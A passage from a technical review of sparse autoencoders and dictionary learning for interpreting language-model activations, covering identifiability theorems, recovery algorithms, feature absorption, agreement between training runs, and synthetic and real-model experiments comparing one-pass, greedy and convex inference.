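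The competing dictionary doesn't have to meet the spark condition, but step 2 uses an enormous amount of data. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 active features from 4,096, and the theorem uses k = 40 times the square of that number, or about 10¹⁹⁴ activations. If we draw the strengths at random, k + 1 activations per support are enough with probability one, or about 10⁹⁸ in total. Nelson and colleagues trained their autoencoders for Pythia-160M on 512 million activations. The two theoretical counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that that many activations are necessary.

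*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) sharpens the theorem in several ways. The data no longer have to contain every support, as long as each feature appears in the same number of supports, r, and no other feature appears in all r of them. For example, we could arrange 4,096 features in a 64 × 64 grid and use only the 64 rows and 64 columns as supports. Each feature is the only one its row and column share, so 128 supports are enough for k = 64. Each support still needs a huge number of activations, because the proof must rule out a competing dictionary that spreads them over all of its own possible supports.

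The conclusion still holds approximately with noise. If the competing dictionary reproduces every activation to within a small enough error ε, its directions are within a constant times ε of the true ones. The constant depends on W and on how varied the codes are.

A third improvement covers dictionaries that are too large, which matters for SAEs because nobody knows the right size. A dictionary with fewer than n directions can't fit the data closely. One with n + m directions that fits closely must contain at least n − (r − 1)m of the true ones, as long as this number is positive. In the grid example r = 2, so a dictionary with 1,000 surplus directions contains at least 3,096 of the 4,096 true ones, but doubling the dictionary's size removes the guarantee. If each feature appears in 40 supports (r = 40), about a hundred surplus directions are enough to remove it.

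A dictionary can be identifiable even if the spark condition fails for some combinations of features. Garfinkle and Hillar take the five axes in five dimensions and add a sixth direction along e₁ + e₃ + e₅. Some activations can then be written using either of two different pairs of features. But if only neighbouring pairs in the cyclic order 1 to 6 are active together, the data still determine all six directions, because the competing pairs never all occur. A model could therefore contain exact relations between its features, like the one between "puppy", "dog" and "young", and its dictionary could still be identifiable.

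### Algorithms that find the dictionary

A uniqueness theorem applies only to a dictionary that already fits the data, and finding such a dictionary is a separate computational problem. Five results from 2014 and 2015 address this problem under assumptions about the random process that generates the codes.

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, start from pairs of activations:

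1. When overlaps are small, the inner product of two activations is large mainly if they share an active feature. Connect every such pair.
2. Activations that all share one feature form a densely connected group. Find these groups by counting how many other activations connect to both members of a pair.
3. Estimate one direction from each group.

This takes polynomial time and works for k up to a constant times the smaller of 1/(μ log d) and a power of n just below √n. At the lowest possible coherence for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, 1/(μ log d) is about 4.6 before multiplying by the constant.

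*Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal et al., 2014) analyses a method that practitioners were already using. The method alternates between two steps. It first fixes the dictionary and finds the codes by minimising the sum of their absolute values, then fixes the codes and refits the dictionary by least squares. If the dictionary has the restricted isometry property and each direction starts within order 1/k² of the truth, every round reduces the error by a constant factor. For k = 40, 1/k² is about 0.0006, ignoring constants, so the method needs a starting point from a clustering step like the one above.

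*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2015) allows far more active features. Its algorithm uses higher moments of the activations to recover each direction to any fixed accuracy. It runs in polynomial time when k/n is at most n^(−c) for some constant c > 0, which includes values of k well above √d. When k is a small constant fraction of n, the running time grows slightly faster than any polynomial. The theorem limits the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW but not the overlap of any single pair of directions, although the algorithm cannot distinguish directions that are closer together than the chosen accuracy.

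Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2015), in *Sparse and Spurious*, study the loss instead of an algorithm. They prove that the Lasso objective, averaged over many activations and minimised over both codes and dictionary, has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and some outliers. The theorem requires cumulative coherence μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4, which allows at most 7 active features in the 768-dimensional example. Other local minima may exist, so the theorem does not guarantee that training from a random start ends near the true dictionary.

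| Result | Limit on overlap | Limit on k, up to constants | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Ge and Moitra | low coherence μ | 1/(μ log d), and just below √n | none needed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | restricted isometry | below √d | within order 1/k² |
| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | largest eigenvalue of WᵀW | a small fraction of n | none needed |
| Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach | μ₁(k) ≤ 1/4 | 1/μ | close to the true dictionary |

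*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, 2015) presents the method closest to SAE training. The method thresholds the inner products of the activation with the current directions, as a one-pass encoder does, and then takes a gradient-like step on the dictionary. The learned directions approach the true ones if they start within order 1/log d of them and k is at most of order 1/(μ log d).

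All these theorems assume that positive and negative strengths balance, so that the contributions of other features average out. Non-negative strengths break this assumption. Subtracting one activation from another restores the balance on average, but it doubles the number of active features, and features from the same activation still share a sign. The theorems also assume that features are active nearly independently, which matters more, as the next example shows.

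### A child that never appears without its parent

Let p be the direction for "dog" and c a perpendicular direction for "collie". Every text about a collie is also about a dog, so "collie" is never active without "dog". We can compare the true dictionary, which contains p and c, with one that contains p and q = (p + c)/√2.

| Text | Activation | Code with p and c | Code with p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
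| about some other dog | p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| about a collie | p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Both dictionaries reproduce every activation exactly, but the second uses at most one active feature per text. If 10% of texts are about dogs and 2% are about collies, the first dictionary averages 0.12 active features per text and the second averages 0.10. A method that minimises reconstruction error and then sparsity therefore selects the second dictionary. Its directions have a cosine of 0.707, although the true feature directions are orthogonal.

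Chanin and colleagues named this effect absorption in *A is for Absorption*. The "collie" direction has absorbed part of the "dog" direction, and the learned "dog" feature does not activate on texts about collies. In one of the paper's examples, a learned feature for words that begin with S does not activate on the word "short", which has its own feature.

Penalising the sum of absolute values leads to absorption even when the two strengths differ. Suppose "dog" has strength a and "collie" strength b, and the learned "collie" direction makes an angle θ with p. The code then puts b/sin θ on the tilted direction and a − b/tan θ on p. As long as neither is negative, they add up to

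a + b tan(θ/2).

This sum is a + b at the true angle of 90 degrees. It falls steadily as the learned direction tilts towards p, until p's coefficient in the code reaches zero at tan θ = b/a. When the strengths are equal, this happens at 45 degrees, where the sum has fallen from 2a to 1.41a.

If we instead count active features, and a and b vary independently, every tilted direction does equally well, because nearly all collie texts need two features at any angle. The data then determine the plane that contains p and c, but not the direction of c within it. This case does not meet Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports, because every support that contains "collie" also contains "dog".

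A model whose true features are p and q, which never occur together, would produce the same activations. Calling the second dictionary wrong therefore requires evidence from outside the activations, such as how later layers use the two directions. Shi and colleagues describe one theorem that relies on this kind of extra access. Its algorithm chooses the inputs to an unknown function and recovers the function's directions from the noisy outputs. SAE training usually has access only to a sample of activations.

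A large dictionary could still contain q even if a few texts mentioned collies without dogs. It would also need c, because p and q can't reproduce c with non-negative strengths. But if the dictionary had room for all three directions and the strengths were equal, each of these texts would need only one active feature. *C²R* (2026) starts from a similar system with one parent and one child, and adds a training penalty on each learned direction and its nearest neighbour when the pair looks like fragments of one feature. This kind of penalty could also separate features that really overlap.

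*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* attributes several such failures to the training objective, so more data or a better optimiser would not remove them. Its model adds non-negative multiples of feature directions and measures how much of the remaining activation projects above a sparsity threshold. Merging two features into one direction, or splitting one feature into several, can directly improve this objective. Absorption arises step by step, because each selected direction changes what remains for the next.

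The paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, the set of inputs on which it is active. In the dog example, the learned "dog" feature has exactly the right direction but the wrong activation pattern, since it misses the collies. The learned "collie" feature is active on exactly the right texts, but its direction is 45 degrees off. According to the paper, the two kinds of recovery coincide only under special conditions, for instance when single features dominate the inputs on which they are active.

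### What the sparse autoencoder theorems establish

The classical algorithms differ from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so several recent papers analyse the loss or training of SAEs directly. Their positive results cover data that is much sparser or more regular than language models are likely to produce.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an SAE whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder, with no biases and no sparsity penalty. The paper assumes that features are independent and non-negative. When overlapping directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary is a minimum of the reconstruction loss, with codes ReLU(WᵀWx). This encoder is the ReLU readout from the earlier example of three directions at 120 degrees, so it can also halve a strength or lose a feature. For two opposite directions with strengths 1 and 0.8, it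 returns 0.2 and 0.

The directions are correct in both examples, so the failure is in the codes. In the second example, no decoder could do better from h alone, because h contains only the difference between the two strengths. The theorem therefore groups information lost to superposition with errors that a better encoder could correct.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery in the limit where each feature is almost never active. An input then has at most one active feature, and if no two directions have a positive cosine, ReLU removes all interference. With exactly n learned directions, the true dictionary is also the only minimum. The cosine condition also limits the number of features, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most 2d non-zero vectors whose pairwise inner products are all zero or negative. In 768 dimensions the limit is 1,536 features, so the theorem can't apply to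 a dictionary of 4,096.

One proposal for less sparse data is to give less weight in the loss to the coordinates of h that mix more features. This is proposed because the reconstruction error is the squared length of W(x − x̂), which can be small even when the error x − x̂ in the code is large.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) lets the encoder and decoder differ, again without biases. It replaces the loss with a sum over inputs that contain a single feature. If there are n features, each active with probability p, this changes the loss by at most C(np)², where C is the largest squared error on any input. The approximation is therefore accurate only if np, the expected number of active features, is well below one.

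Within this approximation, an SAE can reach zero loss without learning any true direction. For example, suppose the true features are the two axes of a plane, and the SAE learns u₁ = (1, 1)/√2, u₂ = (1, −1)/√2 and −u₂. The first axis is 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ and the second is 0.71u₁ + 0.71(−u₂), so a ReLU encoder with these three directions reproduces both axes exactly, but it uses two learned features for each true one. If the SAE could use only one direction for each input, it would have to learn the axes, by Hillar and Sommer's argument for k = 1. The result therefore shows that an SAE can learn the wrong directions when its sparsity constraint is too loose, but it does not prove that a correctly sparse SAE could also do so.

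Tang and colleagues also prove that the loss has many partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower it. In their example, one learned feature responds to both of two perpendicular features and reconstructs each as their average, while a second learned feature is never active. They also show that when a parent feature always appears with one of several child features, an encoder can give one child its own learned feature and leave the other children to the parent's, which is the pattern of absorption. These results show that such solutions exist, but the theorems don't give the probability that training stops at a partial minimum, and changing the encoder and decoder together may still lower the loss there. As a remedy, they suggest tying some learned directions to known features, which supplies information from outside the activations.

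One theorem does follow training to the true features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery for a method called bias adaptation, which adjusts the bias of each learned feature during training to keep it active on a small share of the inputs without letting it fall silent. They assume that activations are sparse, non-negative combinations of more than d unknown features, and they give a formal condition for identifying those features. In outline, the argument is as follows:

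1. With enough learned features, some start slightly closer to a given true feature than chance would suggest.
2. The inner product of a learned direction with an activation behaves approximately like a Gaussian variable, because it adds up many small contributions. A strongly negative bias filters out most inputs where the matching true feature is inactive.
3. The gradient averages over the inputs that remain. The true feature is over-represented among them, so the learned direction moves towards it, and the filter becomes more selective at the next step.

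This theorem covers non-negative strengths, which the classical algorithms do not. It applies to the simple version of the method on data from the assumed model. Chen and colleagues' experiments on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters used an improved variant, which divides the learned features into groups. The theorem does not show that those models' activations fit the assumptions, or that TopK or sum-of-absolute-values training would succeed on the same data.

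### When two training runs must agree

We can compare two training runs of the same SAE without knowing the true features. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data produce almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign.

A stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. Take four directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0.5)/1.118 and (0.5, 1)/1.118. The activation (1, 1) can be written with strength 1 on each of the first two directions or strength 0.745 on each of the last two. Two encoders can therefore share this dictionary and produce identical reconstructions without sharing any active features. Nelson and colleagues extend the example to any k ≥ 2 by placing the whole dictionary in a k-dimensional subspace. This extreme construction proves that the failure is possible, but it does not show that the dictionaries of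 trained SAEs behave this way. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* also finds that an exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary do not guarantee correct codes, and traces part of the error to coherence.

To rule out such ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues impose the restricted isometry inequality only on sets of features that can occur as the union of the features active in two independent inputs. For each such set, the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for some δ below 1. Unlike the classical property, this condition can be estimated from a sample of activations.

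The theorem also assumes, for both runs, that

- for every feature, two of the observed supports have only that feature in common, and for every pair of features, two disjoint observed supports contain one each;
- the strengths on each support vary freely enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space;
- every activation has bounded length and a reconstruction error of at most ε, with ε small enough;
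- each code is the least-squares fit on its own support.

The first assumption places every pair of features in some observed union, so δ is at least the coherence of the dictionary. Restricting the property to observed data relaxes the condition on large sets of features, but not on pairs.

The proof resembles that of Hillar and Sommer, with approximate subspaces in place of exact ones:

1. Take a support S from the first run, and find k sufficiently different activations with this support that also share a support T in the second run. Both runs reconstruct these activations to within ε, so the spans of S and T nearly coincide.
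2. Take two supports from the first run that share only feature i. The isometry condition keeps the rest of their spans apart, by an angle whose sine is at least α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²). The two matching supports in the second run must therefore also share exactly one feature.
3. The direction of that feature differs from wᵢ, up to sign, by at most a constant times ε. Since both runs fit their codes by least squares on well-conditioned sets of directions, the codes are close too.

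The first version of Step 1 contained an error. Nelson and colleagues found it after the paper was accepted, while formalising the proof in Lean, a proof checker, with help from GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed only that each support has k sufficiently different activations, but those activations must also share a support in the second run. The assumption that strengths fill a region fixes the error.

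The theorem's constants restrict it to errors very close to zero. Let ζ be the smallest singular value of the matrix of codes in step 1, which measures how different the k activations are. For δ = 0.5 and k = 40, the theorem requires ε to be below 0.0027ζ. If ζ were 1 and each active feature had a strength of about 1, the error would have to stay below about 0.04% of the activation's length. Their standard TopK SAE for Pythia-160M leaves an average error of about 41%. The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is far smaller than 1, below 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰ of the length of the longest activation, because the proof covers the case where the second run spreads the activations over all 3 × 10⁹⁶ possible supports. ζ may be much larger on real data, but the theorem does not show that it is.

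Agreement between runs is also a weaker property than recovery of the true features. Nelson and colleagues say that their theorem can't establish that an SAE has found a particular ground truth. If two runs produce conflicting dictionaries, at least one must be wrong, but agreement is at most supporting evidence that the true features were recovered. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did find a correlation of 0.90 between agreement and recovery on synthetic data.

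Absorption can lead two runs to agree on the wrong dictionary. Suppose "dog" and "collie" have equal strengths. Their true dictionary fails the first assumption, because no two supports have only "collie" in common. The absorbed dictionary can meet all the assumptions. Its "dog" and "collie" features are never active together, and their cosine of 0.707 is compatible with a δ below 1. Two runs could therefore satisfy the theorem's assumptions and agree on every direction and code, while both place "collie" 45 degrees from its true direction.

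## Experiments comparing greedy, convex and one-pass recovery

In experiments on synthetic data, the choice between one-pass and iterative inference matters most during training, because it affects which dictionary an autoencoder learns. Changing the inference method after training helps only if the dictionary is already good. On real activations, researchers compare methods by classification accuracy or by the model's loss.

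### Convex inference with the true dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated activations from random directions, with 50 to 10,000 features. Ten features were active at a time, each with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained several kinds of SAE on these activations and compared them with FISTA, a fast Lasso solver, which they gave the true dictionary. They also tested classical dictionary learning by alternating minimisation, using FISTA to find the codes.

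The test data contained combinations of features that were absent from the training data. Whenever feature 1 was active in training, the other nine active features came from the first half of the list, but in the test they came from the second half. A method that relies on which features usually occur together should do badly on this test.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored each method by matching each learned feature with one true feature and averaging the correlations between their strengths. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to order and scale. With the true dictionary, FISTA scored at least 0.95 at every size on familiar combinations. For unfamiliar combinations, the paper's conclusion gives a lower figure of 0.83. On these, a classifier trained on FISTA's codes was about 97% accurate at predicting whether the strength of feature 1 was above ½.

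The activations therefore contained enough information for a convex method to recover the codes. The true directions were random, so these scores don't measure how well FISTA recovers strongly overlapping features.

### Why unfamiliar combinations are hard

The three directions at 120 degrees are enough to reproduce the problem. Suppose features 1 and 2 occur together in training, and so do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. We want a linear probe that detects whether x₁ is above ½.

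1. To be right on every training activation with features 1 and 2, the probe must give w₁ a score of 1 and w₂ a score of 0.
2. The three directions add up to zero, so the probe must give w₃ a score of −1. It therefore computes x₁ − x₃.
3. This causes no errors in training. When features 2 and 3 are active, the score is −x₃, which is correctly below ½.
4. When features 1 and 3 are active, the probe misses every case where x₁ is above ½ but x₁ − x₃ is not. For strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%, where guessing would give 50%.

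A more powerful encoder doesn't solve the problem. In a similar example with three features in a plane, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder. The encoder recovered the codes almost perfectly on the training combinations, but on the new combination of features 1 and 3, it assigned every activation to a pair it had seen in training. When the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, activations with features 1 and 3 fill the third of the plane between w₁ and w₃, where no training activation falls, so the training data don't determine what the encoder does there. A convex solver doesn't need examples from that region because it computes each code from the dictionary.

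### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs as usual and then computed the codes with FISTA instead of the encoder. This should work well if the encoder is the only weak part of an SAE, but it brought little improvement for most designs. Their scores stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning scored 0.75–0.95 in the same comparison. With 5,000 features, tuning the sparsity penalty raised the score for ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders from about 0.25 to 0.4, but FISTA with the true dictionary scored about 0.95.

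FISTA couldn't help much because the learned directions were wrong. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between the learned and true directions was only 0.2–0.35. The encoders also selected the wrong features. A TopK autoencoder activated the correct number, ten, but on average only 0.3 of them were right. A ReLU autoencoder activated about 120, of which about one was right. Refitting the strengths by least squares made the codes worse, as we would expect when the wrong features are selected.

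The TopK autoencoder with 100 features was an exception. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 using the autoencoder's dictionary, even on unfamiliar combinations. In the experiment on training-set size, which also used 100 features, the TopK encoder's own codes scored no more than about 0.45. The encoder was therefore weaker than the dictionary, and replacing it with FISTA helped a great deal. The paper is inconsistent about whether TopK keeps this advantage in larger dictionaries. According to the text, the advantage disappears at 5,000 features, but according to a figure caption, the average cosine stays above 0.9 at every size.

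### Too many features or too little data

Classical dictionary learning also failed on the largest problems, scoring about 0.3 with 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. However, the experiment used 5,000 training activations at every size, so the larger dictionaries had far less data per feature.

| Features | Training activations | Activations containing each feature | Score of classical dictionary learning |
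|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | about 10 | about 0.5 |
| 100 | 1,000 | about 100 | about 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | about 5 | about 0.3 |

With 100 features, the method needed about 100 examples of each feature to work well. A set of 5,000 activations provides about that many examples per feature when there are 500 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that 500 is also the largest number of features at which dictionary learning succeeds in this experiment, so a shortage of data could explain much of the decline.

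The SAEs still recovered features poorly when given more data. With 100 features and up to 100,000 activations, the TopK and ReLU SAEs' scores levelled off at 0.35–0.45, and JumpReLU's fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. But this result may depend on how the SAEs were trained, because Korznikov and colleagues' TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of 3,200 directions that occurred equally often.

### Independent and clustered directions

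Nelson and colleagues used much more data, about 82 million activations, to learn 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions with 40 features active. They ran one version of the experiment with independently drawn directions and another with clustered directions drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Neither version included noise.

Nelson and colleagues trained each kind of SAE several times and measured how well the runs agreed. The standard one-pass encoder computes the code in a single step, while the multistep encoder makes five updates with a learned matrix, as in LISTA. Both keep the 40 entries with the largest absolute values, because the true strengths could be negative. They also ran OMP on each learned dictionary as a reference. The last two columns of the table give the approximate number of active features, out of 40, that two runs shared.

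| True directions | Encoder in training | Squared length unexplained | Average cosine between runs | Shared features, encoder | Shared features, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent | one-pass | 32% | 0.94 | 26 | 38 |
| independent | multistep, overlap penalty | 0.1% | 1.00 | 40 | 40 |
| clustered | one-pass | 30% | 0.80 | 23 | 32 |
| clustered | one-pass, overlap penalty | 32% | 0.84 | 27 | 33 |
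| clustered | multistep, overlap penalty | 4% | 0.93 | 37 | 37 |

For a one-pass SAE, clustering the directions reduced the agreement between dictionaries from 0.94 to 0.80 and the number of features shared by the OMP codes from 38 to 32. With the multistep encoder, the dictionaries agreed almost as closely on clustered directions as the one-pass dictionaries did on independent ones. The overlap penalty can't explain most of this improvement, because it had little effect with a one-pass encoder.

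Training with the multistep encoder also improved the dictionary. On clustered directions, OMP codes from different runs shared 33 features with dictionaries trained using a one-pass encoder and 37 with dictionaries trained using a multistep encoder. Replacing the encoder after training therefore can't provide all the benefit of training with a better one.

The OMP results for independent directions also fit the TopK exception above. In both cases the learned directions had an average cosine of about 0.93, measured against the true directions in one case and between runs in the other. In both, an iterative method gave much better or more consistent codes than the trained encoder. Replacing the encoder stops helping when the directions are too inaccurate, but neither experiment shows how accurate they need to be.

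Runs can agree on incorrect codes, but in the multistep result for independent directions, the autoencoder also reproduced the activations almost exactly. Because the data were noiseless, Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem implies that it had almost certainly found the true directions. A dictionary of thousands of features is therefore learnable with enough data and a suitable encoder.

An ordinary TopK autoencoder did much worse, sharing only about 8 of its 40 active features between runs on independent directions. It allows only positive strengths, so it would need two opposite directions to represent each true feature, but it had room for only one. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about one-pass inference in general.

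The strengths were also unusually similar. Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 Gaussian values for each activation and kept the 40 largest in absolute value, so the strongest was typically only about 1.4 times the weakest. Similar strengths help one-pass encoders and make recovery harder for greedy methods, yet the one-pass encoder was still much less consistent than OMP.

Penalising overlap also risks pushing the learned directions further apart than the true ones, which may have happened with the one-pass encoder in the clustered experiment. With that encoder, the penalty lowered the average squared distance between the eigenvalues and 1 to 0.095, slightly below what we would expect for random directions. With the multistep encoder and the same penalty, the average was 0.230. The multistep autoencoder fitted the data much better, so 0.230 is probably closer to the value for the true directions.

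### Overlapping siblings in a feature tree

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests MP-SAE, the autoencoder that uses matching pursuit, on features arranged in a tree. Three of the 11 parent features have three children each, and the 11 parents count as siblings of one another. A child is active only when its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Parents are perpendicular to their children, while siblings have a cosine of about 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 with each other.

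At cosines of 0 and 0.3, MP-SAE recovered the dictionary and the codes exactly. ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders showed absorption, with the learned child directions tilting towards their parents. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, sometimes avoided absorption but gave siblings negative cosines or lost the overlap between them. At 0.6, MP-SAE recovered only part of the overlap. At 0.9, every method did badly, and MP-SAE used one learned child feature for each parent instead of three.

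These failures come from learning the dictionary, not from the limits of one-pass or greedy inference. The 20 feature directions are linearly independent in 20 dimensions, so W has an inverse. An encoder that multiplies h by this inverse recovers every code in one pass, at any of these overlaps. Matching pursuit with the true dictionary also recovers every code, even at an overlap of 0.9. At most two features are active, a parent and its child, and no inactive direction overlaps with both, so the coefficients in the exact recovery condition add up to at most 0.9. Because the active directions are perpendicular, matching pursuit finishes in at most two steps.

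The training objectives help explain why MP-SAE avoided absorption. The other autoencoders had a target of 1.36 active features on average, the true number. An absorbed dictionary uses fewer features on activations with a child, so it can use more on other activations and still meet the target. MP-SAE had no such target and kept adding features until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or its set of active features stopped changing.

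The earlier example of "dog" and "collie" shows the effect when their strengths vary independently around 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the experiment. In an absorbed dictionary, the learned "collie" direction lies halfway between the two true directions. Matching pursuit selects this direction first, which leaves a residual whenever the two strengths differ. It can reduce the residual further only if "dog" is stronger. The final residual's average length is about 0.14 when "dog" is stronger and 0.20 when "collie" is, while the true dictionary leaves no residual. Minimising reconstruction error therefore pushes MP-SAE towards the true directions. Since MP-SAE differed from the other autoencoders in both its encoder and its sparsity rule, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

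### Probing real activations

A method can support accurate classification without recovering the features. In one of Barin-Pacela and colleagues' synthetic experiments, a linear readout trained on the true feature strengths had an average correlation of only 0.07 with them. Yet given one activation with feature 1's strength above ½ and another with it below ½, the readout would rank the two correctly about 93% of the time. Probing accuracy on real activations is therefore weak evidence about whether a method has recovered the features.

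Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned 16,384 directions from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, then trained a classifier on the resulting codes for each of eight text-classification datasets. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard error over three training runs.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from convex dictionary learning | 95.79% ± 0.06 |
| Raw activations | 95.62% ± 0.04 |
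| Codes from a TopK autoencoder | 94.63% ± 0.05 |

Codes from convex dictionary learning beat the TopK codes on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points. They beat raw activations on six of the eight, but by less than 0.2 points on average.

This comparison changes the dictionary and the inference method together, so we can't attribute the advantage over TopK to convex inference alone. It also uses familiar combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so they couldn't test whether the synthetic results for unfamiliar combinations hold for language models.

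On the smaller model Pythia-70M, convex dictionary learning scored 92.38%, while raw activations and SAE codes both scored 92.21%. The eight test sets contain about 8,000 examples in total, so the 0.17-point difference is about 14 answers, which is similar to the variation between training runs with raw activations. The training set had only 50,000 tokens, about 10,000 times fewer than Nelson and colleagues used for Pythia-160M, so the result may not hold for fully trained autoencoders.

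Probing can also miss differences that show up in other measures. Nelson and colleagues compared four autoencoders on Pythia-160M and found probing accuracies between 90.6% and 90.9% for all of them. But when they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the language-model loss was 3.91 for the multistep encoder, 3.97 for ordinary TopK and 4.00 for a one-pass encoder with the same overlap penalty as the multistep one.

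### Matching pursuit and hard thresholding on real models

Vompa used the same kind of loss measurement to compare a one-pass TopK autoencoder with two iterative ones, MP-SAE and IHT-SAE (which uses iterative hard thresholding). The experiment used layer 18 of the language model Qwen3-4B and layer 5 of CLIP, a model that represents images and text. Each autoencoder had four times as many directions as the activations had dimensions, and at most 32 features could be active. The table shows how much the loss rose when reconstructions replaced the activations, averaged over three training runs.

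| Encoder | Loss increase, Qwen3-4B | Loss increase, CLIP | Variance explained, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.100 | 0.056 | 70.0% |
| Hard thresholding, 4 updates | 0.098 | 0.029 | 75.1% |
| Hard thresholding, 8 updates | 0.125 | 0.023 | 75.8% |
| Hard thresholding, 16 updates | 0.132 | 0.026 | 75.8% |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.041 | 0.020 | 76.2% |

On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit reduced the loss increase by more than half compared with TopK, while hard thresholding gave no clear improvement. Hard thresholding with 16 updates takes about as much computation as 32 steps of matching pursuit, so extra computation doesn't explain matching pursuit's better result. On CLIP, both methods were much better than TopK, and they differed from each other by about as much as results varied between runs.

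On Qwen3-4B, all five methods explained between 99.88% and 99.90% of the variance, probably because a few very large components account for nearly all of it. The rest of the activation can matter for the model's predictions while contributing almost nothing to the variance.

Vompa attributes the results to feature strengths decaying faster in the language model than in CLIP. Matching pursuit can subtract the few dominant features before selecting weaker ones. This explanation is consistent with the OMP guarantee for decaying strengths.

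The guarantee for hard thresholding suggests why very strong features could be a problem for it. At δ₃ₖ = 0.5, it ensures only that 16 updates reduce the error to about 3% of its initial length. If one feature is a thousand times stronger than another, an error of that size can still hide the weaker feature. But more updates should then help, and the loss increase on Qwen3-4B instead rose from 0.098 with 4 updates to 0.132 with 16. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the difficulty of training a longer chain of updates.

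Vompa's evidence for the decay comes from the strengths in the learned codes, which depend partly on the encoder. In matching pursuit, each contribution can't be longer than the current residual, and the residual never grows, so the method tends to produce decaying strengths whatever the true ones are. The two models also differ in size, training data and type of input. To isolate the effect of decay, we would need to vary only the strengths, which is possible with synthetic data.

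Costa and colleagues observed a similar effect on overlap when they trained MP-SAE and four one-pass autoencoders on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. MP-SAE reconstructed the images best. Its dictionary had more cumulative overlap than the others, but the directions it selected for a single image overlapped less. The algorithm partly explains this lower overlap, because once matching pursuit has subtracted one direction, near-duplicates of it match the residual poorly, so it rarely selects them next. The low overlap among selected directions therefore doesn't show that the true active features were well separated.

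### Comparing greedy and convex methods fairly

These results favour iterative inference over a single pass, but they don't establish whether greedy or convex methods are better. The probing results for Gemma-2-2B don't include a greedy method, and the loss results for Qwen3-4B don't include a convex one. The synthetic experiments used different reference solvers on different data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with the true dictionary, and their codes had 10 active features of uneven, positive strength. Nelson and colleagues ran OMP with learned dictionaries, and their codes had 40 active features of nearly equal strength and either sign. One study's score compares recovered codes with the true ones, while the other's compares training runs.

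Vompa compared OMP with two Lasso solvers, ISTA and FISTA, for learning 1,024 random directions from synthetic data. The settings favoured OMP, which was given the exact number of active features. The Lasso solvers used a fixed penalty of λ = 0.5, while the active strengths came from a standard normal distribution. Even without interference, this penalty zeroes every strength below 0.5 in absolute value, removing about 38% of the active features. ISTA also ran for only 10 steps, and FISTA for 50. A fairer test would tune the penalty, refit the selected strengths by least squares, and vary the overlap and the decay of the strengths.

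## Whether language model representations meet the conditions

The guarantees assume that, in a model's activations, each feature has a single direction, few features are active at once, the directions overlap little, and features occur in enough different combinations to tell them apart. Some features lack a single direction, and some don't occur in enough different combinations. The assumption that few features are active at once holds only approximately. Overlap is hard to judge because most measurements of it come from dictionaries learned by an autoencoder, and the autoencoder's design affects the result.

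### Features that need more than one direction

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such a circle to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Moving an activation to another point on the circle changed the model's answer to match.

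We could try to describe this circle with seven directions in its plane, one for each day. If they are evenly spaced, the cosine is 0.62 between neighbouring days and −0.90 between days three apart. Basis pursuit recovers any single active day. But Monday and Wednesday, each at strength 1, add up to Tuesday's direction at strength 1.25. Basis pursuit then returns Tuesday, because it picks the solution with the smallest total strength, and 1.25 is less than 2.

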